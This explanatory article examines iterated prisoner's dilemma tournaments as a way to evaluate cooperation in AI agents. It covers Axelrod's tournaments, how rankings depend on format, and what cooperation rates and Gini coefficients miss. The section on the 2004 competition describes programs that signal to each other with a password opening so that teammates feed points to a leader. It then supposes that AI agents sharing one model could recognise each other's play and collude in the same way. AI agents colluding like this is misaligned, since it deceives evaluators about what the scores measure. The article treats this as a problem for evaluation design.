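# Evaluating cooperative AI with iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments: what population-level measures can and cannot show

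## What is an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament?

An iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament is a competition in which many players meet in pairs, play the same simple game repeatedly, and collect points. In this game, the prisoner's dilemma, what is best for each player alone conflicts with what is best for the pair. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod turned it into a contest between computer programs, and researchers now enter AI systems in similar contests to see whether they cooperate. They usually report results for the whole population of players, including its average scores, how often its members cooperate, which types spread when successful players multiply, and who picks whom as a partner.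 The meaning of these results depends a good deal on how the organisers set up the tournament.

### The game played once

Both players choose at the same moment, without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. The literature uses four letters for the payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. Axelrod's values, which many later studies keep, are 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. One player's points then look like this:

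| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defection pays more in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. Two self-interested players will therefore both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

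The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. For repeated play, researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet again, defecting now can lose a player points later. How much this matters depends on what they know about the end of the match. If both know that it lasts exactly 50 rounds, both defect in round 50 because no round follows it. Their choices in round 49 then cannot affect round 50, so both defect in round 49 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, works only if each player is certain that the other reasons the same way and that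 the other is equally certain about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

Theorists mostly avoid the problem by giving the game no known last round. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average. Experimenters use both fixed and random match lengths. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tests language models against classic strategies in some matches of exactly 50 rounds and others with a 5% chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.95). In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) set the chance of ending at 10%, 25% or 75% (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25).

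How high must δ be before cooperation can hold? The standard test case is tit-for-tat (TFT), the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates with TFT earns R in every round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who always defects against TFT earns T once and P ever after, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating does at least as well when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to

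δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that is 2/4, or 1/2.

A cleverer deviation is to defect and cooperate by turns. TFT answers each move one round late, so the deviator earns T, S, T, S and so on, with an expected total of (T + δS)/(1−δ²). Cooperating does at least as well when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S),

which here is 2/3. Alternation is thus the harder of these deviations to deter. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation with TFT is worth 7.5 points and constant defection 6.5, but alternation is worth about 7.8.

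Steady defection and alternation are the only deviations from steady cooperation that need checking. TFT's next move depends only on its opponent's last move, so the opponent always faces either a cooperation or a defection, and some best reply makes the same choice each time it faces the same move. Such a reply produces steady cooperation, steady defection or alternation. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiment, TFT therefore resists both deviations at δ = 0.9 and 0.75 and neither at 0.25.

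Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, implies that if δ is high enough, there are equilibria with every frequency of mutual cooperation, from none of the rounds to all of them.

Bendor and Swistak (1995) pointed out in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* that published claims conflict on whether strategies such as TFT are "evolutionarily stable", so the term needs care. The thresholds above show only that a lone deviator does not gain. A player who always cooperates scores the same among TFT players as they do, so selection does not remove that player.

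### Strategies and mistakes

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible history of play. Besides TFT, a few others turn up in almost every study:

- ALLC cooperates in every round.
- ALLD defects in every round.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the match.
- Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, starts by cooperating. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S.

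These rules behave very differently once players make mistakes. Researchers model mistakes as noise, a fixed chance that an intended move flips to the other one. For example, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) set this chance at 10% for each player in each round of the noisy matches in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. The table below shows how two copies of the same strategy play after one such flip, when the first player defects by accident in round 5. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

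| Pair | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Grim trigger | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D |

The two TFT players keep punishing each other in turn until another error breaks the pattern, and that error may just as easily lead to mutual defection as to cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a long match, any error rate between zero and one half lowers two TFT players' average payoff to that of players who choose their moves by coin toss, (T+R+P+S)/4. With Axelrod's payoffs, that is 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without errors. In Donninger's tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, TFT finished sixth of twenty-one.

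Win-stay lose-shift recovers within two rounds, but against ALLD it cooperates every other round and so averages half a point per round, while TFT averages nearly one. Payne and Alloui-Cros also included a generous version of TFT, which leaves 10% of defections unpunished and so can break the cycle of retaliation.

### Who meets whom

The most common design is a round-robin, in which each player plays every other player once. With n players, that makes n(n−1)/2 matches, or 276 for the 24 agents in each of Payne and Alloui-Cros's round-robins. Some organisers also have each strategy play a copy of itself.

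Organisers can instead pair players at random, and may draw new pairs after every round. A defector may then never meet the victim again, and retaliation falls on someone else. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five language models with human subjects from an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). The people earned an average of 212.2 points with a fixed partner and 157 with shuffled partners. The score of one model, Phi, rose from 177 to 248, though these are totals for individual agents and chance may account for some of the change. Llama's score fell from 240 to 233, and Qwen, which always cooperated, earned 300 in both conditions.

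Partner selection lets players decide whom they meet. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), every agent sees the others' latest moves and picks one agent to play against. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and popular agents play more rounds. Other designs replace free choice with a fixed rule for staying or leaving. Under "Out-for-Tat", one of the rules in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a pair stays together only if both have just cooperated. A defector loses its partner under this rule, even if the partner never defects in return.

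### What kind of player

The oldest kind of entrant is a program written by a person, like those in Axelrod's tournaments. The public Axelrod Python library now holds about 230 such strategies, so anyone can rerun a tournament or add to it.

Reinforcement learners start without a strategy and learn one from the points they earn. Anastassacos and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an agent stores an estimate of the total future reward for each move in each situation. After every round, it shifts the estimate for the move it just made a little towards the points earned plus the discounted value of the best move in the next situation. Their agents picked a move at random 5% of the time, to explore, and otherwise took the move with the highest estimate. While playing, each agent saw only its opponent's last action, so it could learn only four fixed strategies: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and the reverse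 of TFT.

A language model can play by choosing its moves one at a time during the match. Before every move, Payne and Alloui-Cros sent the model the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the history with the current opponent, and asked for its reasoning followed by a single letter giving its move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* warns that the instructions in the prompt heavily influence how such a player behaves.

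Alternatively, the model writes a strategy in advance and takes no further part. Willis and colleagues asked two models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain English, 25 of each, and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into Python code. They chose this method partly because users can inspect and test a program before deploying it. It also allows far more moves. A tournament among 75 programs, with 1,000 rounds per match, has about 5.5 million, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 model decisions over seven tournaments. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the design to newer models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) applies it to models from four Chinese laboratories.

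Studies of written strategies differ in how much of the model's own work they keep. Willis and colleagues used one model for all the coding and repaired bugs by hand where the intention was clear. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each model codes its own description. The experimenters discard code that fails to run but keep code that runs and plays badly, so poor programming can lower a model's results, an effect Willis and colleagues deliberately excluded. The 2026 paper defines an "agent" as anything that selects actions according to a strategy, not a language model equipped with tools, and most of this literature uses the word the same way.

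### Points, and the word "cooperative"

Not everyone uses Axelrod's payoffs. Anastassacos and colleagues use 4, 3, 1 and 0. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* uses b + c, b, c and 0, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 when b is 2 and c is 1. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 describe a swap in which each player owns something worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other player, and decides whether to hand it over.

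| T/R/P/S | Points each if both cooperate | Points each if both toss coins | δ at which TFT resists ALLD | δ at which TFT resists alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3/1/0 | 3 | 2.25 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4/3/1/0 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/2/1/0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An average of 2 points a round therefore means full cooperation under 3/2/1/0, the same score as coin-tossing under 4/3/1/0, and a lower score than coin-tossing under 5/3/1/0, so raw scores from different studies cannot be compared. Converting them to a common scale does not fully solve the problem for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs of one game by the same factor changed the models' cooperation, although this leaves the incentives unchanged and theory predicts no effect for rational players.

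Writers on these studies use "cooperative" to describe a move, a strategy or a result for the group. A cooperative move is a C. A cooperative strategy is one with a certain disposition, and it may still defect often against some opponents. When Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for "cooperative" strategies with their basic prompt, the resulting programs cooperated in almost every round with one another but in only 37% of rounds against the "aggressive" ones. A cooperative outcome is one in which the group does well, and Anastassacos and colleagues equate the best such outcome with everyone cooperating unconditionally. Most researchers would call TFT a cooperative strategy, yet when two TFT players meet in a long noisy match, half their moves are defections and they earn no more than two players who choose each move by coin toss.

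## What does a tournament score measure?

A tournament score is the number of points an entrant collects over all its matches, given as a total or as an average per match or per round. Organisers rank the entrants by score. Each score depends on the entrant's strategy, the other entrants and the rules the organisers chose, so the ranking does not measure the quality of the strategies alone. Researchers have examined this dependence most closely in the two tournaments that made the method famous.

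### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a contest among computer programs, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. Fourteen programs competed with one another and with RANDOM, which chose each move by coin toss. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the entrants knew the number of rounds in advance. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Two programs that cooperate throughout a match earn 600 points each, and two that always defect earn 200 each. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500, and RANDOM came last with 276.

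Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament, which TFT won again. The 62 new entrants could draw on the lessons of the first, but this time they did not know how long a match would last (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Axelrod had announced a 0.346% chance of ending after each move, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, he drew five lengths at random beforehand and used the same five for every pair. His report lists only four of them, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out the missing one from the average. The five lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves.

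Axelrod attributed TFT's success to five properties. TFT is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, because it answers a defection at once and so discourages the other player from defecting again. It is forgiving, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It is not envious, because it does not try to earn more than its opponent. And it is simple enough for the opponent to understand. The first tournament gave this account some support, since nice programs took the top eight places.

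### Coming first without winning a match

TFT cannot outscore its opponent in a match. Two players' scores differ only because of rounds in which one defects and the other cooperates, and in each such round the defector scores 5 points more. When an opponent starts defecting, TFT is still cooperating, so the opponent gains 5 points on it. Both then defect for as long as the opponent continues. If the opponent returns to cooperating, TFT defects once more and recovers the 5 points. Without noise, TFT therefore finishes every match either level or 5 points behind.

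The scores from the first tournament fit this. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints them in full. Its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted TFT. TFT drew with seven of its fourteen opponents and lost to the other seven by 5 points or less. The opponents that beat it often gained little by it. Joss's program, for instance, beat TFT by 230 points to 225, when steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

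A program's total is the sum of its own points, regardless of how many its opponents earn. Tit for tat (TFT) earned at least 595 points in ten of its fifteen matches, and no other program did so in more than nine. TFT came first because it had fewer bad matches than its rivals, and the number of bad matches a program has depends on which opponents it plays.

### One extra entrant

A small tournament between ALLC, ALLD and TFT illustrates this. Each strategy plays a 10-round match against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round. The table gives the points that the strategy in each row earns.

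| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Total | Total after a second TFT enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |

ALLD wins, mostly because it scores 50 points against ALLC. If a second TFT player enters, everyone plays one more match against TFT. ALLC and each TFT player score 30 points in that match but ALLD scores only 14, so it falls from first place to last even though no strategy has changed.

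The organisers' rules can change the winner just as easily:

- **Matches between copies.** If the organisers leave these out, ALLD wins the first tournament by 64 points to TFT's 39. It also wins after the second TFT enters, by 78 to 69. Only with a third TFT in the field does TFT come first, by 99 to 92.
- **Payoffs.** If T is 4 instead of 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but TFT wins the original three-player tournament by 69 points to 63.
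- **The yardstick.** If the organisers count matches won instead of points, ALLD comes first in every one of these versions. It beats ALLC and TFT, which only draw with each other.

Longer matches do not change the winner of the three-player tournament. ALLD beats TFT by 5 points whether a match lasts 10 rounds or 200.

### Other formats for the first tournament

Rapoport and colleagues asked whether TFT would still win after changes of this kind. They first changed the format, dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. They used Axelrod's published scores to calculate the results for all 756,756 possible divisions. TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and the program that had originally come sixth won 25%.

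This result probably makes TFT look weaker than it was. The reanalysis is better evidence that first place could easily have changed than that TFT played badly. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments, and they cooperate with one another almost throughout, so a few points decide most finals. In the published scores, the eight nice programs' totals against one another are all within 5 points, out of about 4,790. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat TFT by 600 to 595, exactly the score it would get by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. It could time its defections this way because entrants knew the length of the match.

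The original format had a different weakness, because one entry could decide the winner. Axelrod called the programs by Graaskamp and Downing "kingmakers". They finished ninth and tenth but largely decided the order of the nice programs above them. TFT earned 597 points against Graaskamp's program, while the other seven nice programs earned between 307 and 433. If Graaskamp's program is removed and the published scores are added up again, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins with an average of 514 points per match, and TFT comes second with 498.

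Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by wins instead of points. They point out that most sports rank competitors by wins, and that football leagues don't decide the title by total goals. Ranked by wins, TFT comes last with none, and Feld's program, eleventh on points, comes first with 12. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to collect fewer points. These results don't make wins the better measure, because the prisoner's dilemma is not a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who wants points has no reason to care about finishing ahead. But a claim that a player "won" or "performed best" means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

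They have less evidence about payoffs. They suggest that TFT might lose if the organisers made exploitation far more rewarding, with payoffs such as 200, 1, −1 and −200, but they did not run that tournament. They do cite simulations by Kretz, who found that different strategies won under different payoffs.

### Running the second tournament again

Axelrod's second tournament was a single run, and some of its programs made random choices. Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%, so it might have become the famous one if the 1980 run had gone differently. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

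The exact ranking was not fully reproducible. Champion's program, originally second, came twelfth in the new runs. Its surviving code contains an error that let a count of the opponent's cooperative moves carry over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the error, but they cannot tell whether it affected the original result.

They then tested how much the result depended on which strategies entered, by adding strategies from the Axelrod Python library. With one newcomer there are 209 possible tournaments. TFT won 177 of them, and another of the original programs won each of the other 32. In those 32, as in the small example above, adding an entrant that did not itself win changed who did. TFT won 72% of tournaments with two newcomers, 61% with three and 75% with four.

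In *A new preprint*, a blog post about the work, Knight (2025) argues against taking these figures as proof that TFT is robust. He says that Axelrod's field happened to suit TFT especially well, and that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." Many entrants had read about TFT's first victory and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Adding a few newcomers hardly changes a field of 63 such programs.

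Larger changes do alter the outcome. When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise, TFT lost first place and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In a tournament of 272 strategies that combined the original programs with the library, Borufsen's was again the best original program, in sixteenth place. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above it were trained automatically rather than designed by a person. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament of 176 strategies that TFT never won in 50,000 repetitions.

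The winners' properties also changed. Knight and colleagues note that the leading strategies among the 272 did not necessarily follow Axelrod's guidelines and fitted the conclusions of an earlier study better. Under that study's guidelines, a player should be "a little envious", may be clever, and should adjust to how much the rest of the field cooperates. The leading strategies cooperated with one another and exploited weak opponents, but exploitation raises a score only if weak opponents have entered.

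A score may also depend on a small part of the field. Axelrod found that programs' results against five of the opponents in his second tournament accounted for about 98% of the variation in their overall averages. Knight and colleagues obtained 96% in their own runs. A field of 63 entrants can therefore be a much less varied test than one would expect from its size.

### The team that won in 2004

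Twenty years after Axelrod's book on the tournaments, Graham Kendall and other researchers organised an anniversary competition. They added noise and let each entrant submit several programs. In October, the University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that colluded.

The team explains its method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Each of its programs opened a match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. The programs could not communicate in any other way, and because noise might garble the password, the team borrowed error-correcting codes from communications engineering. What happened next depended on whom a program had recognised:

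- Two ordinary team members cooperated for the rest of the match.
- An ordinary member that met the team's chosen leader kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader close to 5 points a round.
- An ordinary member that met an outsider defected from then on, so the outsider could earn little more than 1 point a round.

The leader played TFT against outsiders, so the team's simulations let us compare it directly with an ordinary TFT player in the same field. The table shows average points per round in a tournament with 18 outsiders and 10% noise.

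| Programs in the team | Leader | Ordinary TFT | Best outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.17 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.10 | 2.22 |

As the team grows, the leader and ordinary members score higher and outsiders score lower, although the leader treats outsiders exactly as before. The organisers of the 2004 competition set no limit on entries, and Rogers and colleagues at Southampton submitted four teams of 28 programs each, about half of the 223 programs in the field. Their best leader scored 13% more than the nearest competitor. The organisers capped entries at 20 per institution for the 2005 competition, but Southampton still won the noisy tournament by 5%.

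Slany and Kienreich's *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* describes a rival team's entry, OmegaTitForTat, a version of TFT that detects and repairs deadlocks. It came first or second among the individual strategies in both years, and a version of it finished third in the tournament of 272 strategies. Southampton's leader scored higher in 2004, but the ranking concealed that much of its score came from programs designed to give it points. The same problem could arise in a tournament of AI agents if several entrants run on the same model and recognise one another's style of play, even if nobody planned it. Their scores would then partly measure how many copies of that model had entered.

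### Language models against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports a tournament in which three Microsoft researchers entered language models against 240 classical strategies in September 2025. The models chose their moves one at a time. The prompt described the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent and listed Axelrod's payoffs. The researchers had tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. They ran each pairing 20 times.

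They conclude that language models do at least as well as the best classical strategies. The models usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and switched to defection against hostile ones. The models gained an advantage more slowly against opponents that adapted to them.

The evidence for a high rank is weaker than it sounds. The main result is an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", and the researchers also track how far the models' points exceed their opponents'. Axelrod used neither measure. TFT can never win a match or score more points than its opponent, so a player can beat it on both measures by occasionally exploiting someone. ALLD does best on both in the small tournament above, even when it finishes last on total points. The researchers don't rank the models by total points, so it is unclear where they would have finished under Axelrod's rules. The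 text also doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the result applies to any system in use now.

Even a ranking by points would need a suitable baseline. TFT is the best-known strategy, but it did not win any of the 50,000 tournaments with 176 strategies, so matching TFT in a large and varied field is a modest achievement.

The researchers also describe the models as nice, like Axelrod's successful programs, but they define niceness as cooperating in the first round. Under Axelrod's definition, a player that cooperates once and then defects without provocation is not nice.

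Another experiment, in which the opponent switched strategy halfway through a match, has similar problems. The models took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust and the ten human participants took 5.4, but according to the paper's introduction, the models adapted worse than people. Some of the reported payoffs also look too high. Against opponents that never switched, the models cooperated in 81% of rounds and earned an average of 4.25 points a round. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.19, or about 3.4 points, so the two figures cannot both come from the same rounds.

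### From a ranking to a payoff table

A tournament score measures how well an entrant did against a particular field under a particular format. Researchers can make it more informative by publishing the full payoff table, which gives the average payoff of every type of agent against every type, including itself. Readers can then recalculate the results without a kingmaker or with a second copy of an entrant, and see which opponents a leader scored its points against. Rapoport and colleagues could test hundreds of thousands of alternative tournaments because Axelrod had printed his scores match by match, and Knight and colleagues built almost 79 million tournaments from one set of stored matches. Recalculating results this way works only if agents carry nothing over from one match to the next. An agent that keeps learning during the tournament, or remembers earlier opponents, might play differently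 in another field, so the organisers would have to run the matches again.

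## What does a cooperation rate leave out?

Scores and payoff tables record what the players earned. To describe how they played, researchers usually report the cooperation rate of a player, a pair or a whole population, which is the share of their moves that are cooperative. Some studies rely heavily on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which tests language models in morally framed versions of the game, uses a player's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma as its measure of moral behaviour. But the rate doesn't show who made the cooperative moves, when they made them, or what they were responding to.

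### Three matches with the same rate

Suppose two players together cooperate in exactly half of their moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they could have got there in very different ways:

| What the players do | Cooperation rate | Points per round for each | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest | 50% | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One always defects and the other always cooperates | 50% | 5 and 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
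| They take turns exploiting each other | 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Average payoff doesn't solve the problem. It ranks one-sided exploitation above the match in which both players earn 2 points, although the exploited player earns nothing. This happens because a round with a single defector pays the pair 5 points, while a round of mutual cooperation and a round of mutual defection pay 6 and 2, or 4 on average. If c is the pair's cooperation rate and m is the share of rounds in which only one of them cooperates, the average payoff per player is

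1 + 2c + m/2.

At any given cooperation rate, then, the average rises with the amount of exploitation.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the last term disappears and the average score per round is 1 + 2c, which is the cooperation rate in different units. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses these payoffs. Its human subjects cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with shuffled partners. The formula exactly reproduces their average scores over 100 rounds, 212.2 and 157 points, from these rates. The human scores therefore add no information to the human cooperation rates.

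### Who gets the points

Researchers can tell the three matches apart by counting the four joint outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the first player's move. If the players always make the same move, half the rounds are CC and half are DD. If the first player exploits the second throughout, every round is DC. If they take turns, half are CD and half are DC. Researchers who add CD and DC together cannot distinguish exploitation from turn-taking.

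Evaluators can also measure how the players share the points. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) studies learning agents that harvest a shared resource. It argues that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so it reports several, including the group's total payoff and a measure of equality. A simpler check is to find the lowest payoff in the group, which in the table belongs to the exploited player.

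The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. For N players with payoffs R₁ to R_N, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The numerator sums the payoff gaps between all pairs of players, counting each pair twice. Equality is 1 − G. For payoffs of 5 and 0, G is (5 + 5)/(2 × 2 × 5), or 0.5. In the other two matches, G is 0.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) interprets an equality score of 0 as one agent taking all the rewards. Under the formula above, a finite group's score never reaches 0. If one of N players earns everything, equality is 1/N, which is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.04 for 24 agents, so comparing scores across group sizes requires care. The coefficient also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 point to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged, but it changes payoffs of 5 and 0 to 6 and 1,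 which lowers G from 0.5 to about 0.36.

A low Gini coefficient doesn't show that the players treat one another well. In a population of ALLD players, G is 0 because everyone earns 1 point a round. G is also 0 if Ann always exploits Bob, Bob always exploits Carol and Carol always exploits Ann, because all three finish with the same total even though every match was as one-sided as it could be. When agents choose their partners, G can be high even if they treat one another well, since some earn more just by playing more games. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and many of the measures it covers only make sense for a particular task.

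### How players respond

None of these figures shows how a player reacts to its opponent. Researchers measure this with conditional cooperation rates, which give the chance that a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each outcome is written with the player's own move first, so CD means that it cooperated and its opponent defected.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
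|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ALLD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Axelrod's terms correspond fairly directly to these rates. A nice player opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating after CC. A retaliatory player has a low rate after CD. A forgiving player has a high rate after DC, when the opponent has gone back to cooperating and the player's last move was a punishment.

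Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, recorded how often each entrant cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, across thousands of tournaments with entrants drawn from a pool of 195 strategies. In the example they print, the strategies in first and fourth place have almost the same overall cooperation rate (70.5% and 70.6%) but behave very differently after particular outcomes. After mutual defection, the winner cooperated 80% of the time and the fourth-place strategy 12%. After defecting against a cooperator, the winner cooperated 57% of the time and the fourth-place strategy never did.

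A high cooperation rate is also not consistently associated with success. In fixed-length tournaments without noise, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher, with a correlation of 0.32. With noise of up to 10%, they tended to finish lower, with a correlation of similar size. When match length was also random, this tendency was about twice as strong.

Studies of language models have also begun to report responses, though often in less detail. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, shows how often each model plays each action after a given action by its co-player. These figures show retaliation, but they combine CC and DC, so they can't distinguish a model that maintains cooperation from one that restores it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* measures how often a player repeats its opponent's previous move. TFT scores 100% on this measure, but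 so does ALLC if its opponent always cooperates.

Even all four rates together may not fully describe a strategy. Its moves may depend on more than the previous round, in which case each rate averages over situations that the strategy treats differently. And a rate can't be calculated for a situation that never comes up.

### When everyone cooperates

Without noise, a population of ALLC players and a population of TFT players both have a cooperation rate of 100%. Every outcome is CC, so everyone earns 3 points a round and the Gini coefficient is 0. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, which never occurs in either population.

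Suppose one ALLD player joins nine players of either kind. Each player plays every other player once, in a 10-round match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Nine ALLC, one ALLD | Nine TFT, one ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate of all ten | 90% | 81% |
| Average points of all ten | 261 | 236.7 |
| Points of each original player | 240 | 249 |
| Points of the defector | 450 | 126 |

The ALLC population has the higher cooperation rate and the higher average payoff. It even has the higher lowest payoff, because in the TFT population the lowest earner is the defector. All three measures favour the population that one player is exploiting, and TFT's rate is lower precisely because it stops cooperating with someone who never cooperates back. The difference shows only in the points of each type, or in the rate of cooperation after CD. (Whether defectors would then spread is a question for evolutionary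 simulations.)

A group of agents that has met only cooperators will have a perfect cooperation rate whether it consists of always-cooperate (ALLC) players, tit-for-tat (TFT) players or a mixture. Evaluators who want to know whether AI agents cooperate safely therefore need to include some opponents that defect.

### Early language models against random opponents

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) objected that most earlier work on language models had counted decisions and neglected patterns of behaviour. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which have since been superseded. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers tested probabilities from 0 to 1 and repeated each game 100 times.

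The models responded differently to hostility. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, and then it cooperated almost all the time. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer, but quickly became cooperative once that rate passed 60 or 70%. GPT-3.5 was the least responsive. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with hostile opponents and did not cooperate fully even with one that never defected.

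Fontana and colleagues then compared the models' sequences of moves with known strategies. Llama 3 most resembled grim trigger throughout. The other two resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents and ALLC once the opponent cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds. The models were usually not the first to defect, but unlike TFT, none was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same time under any condition.

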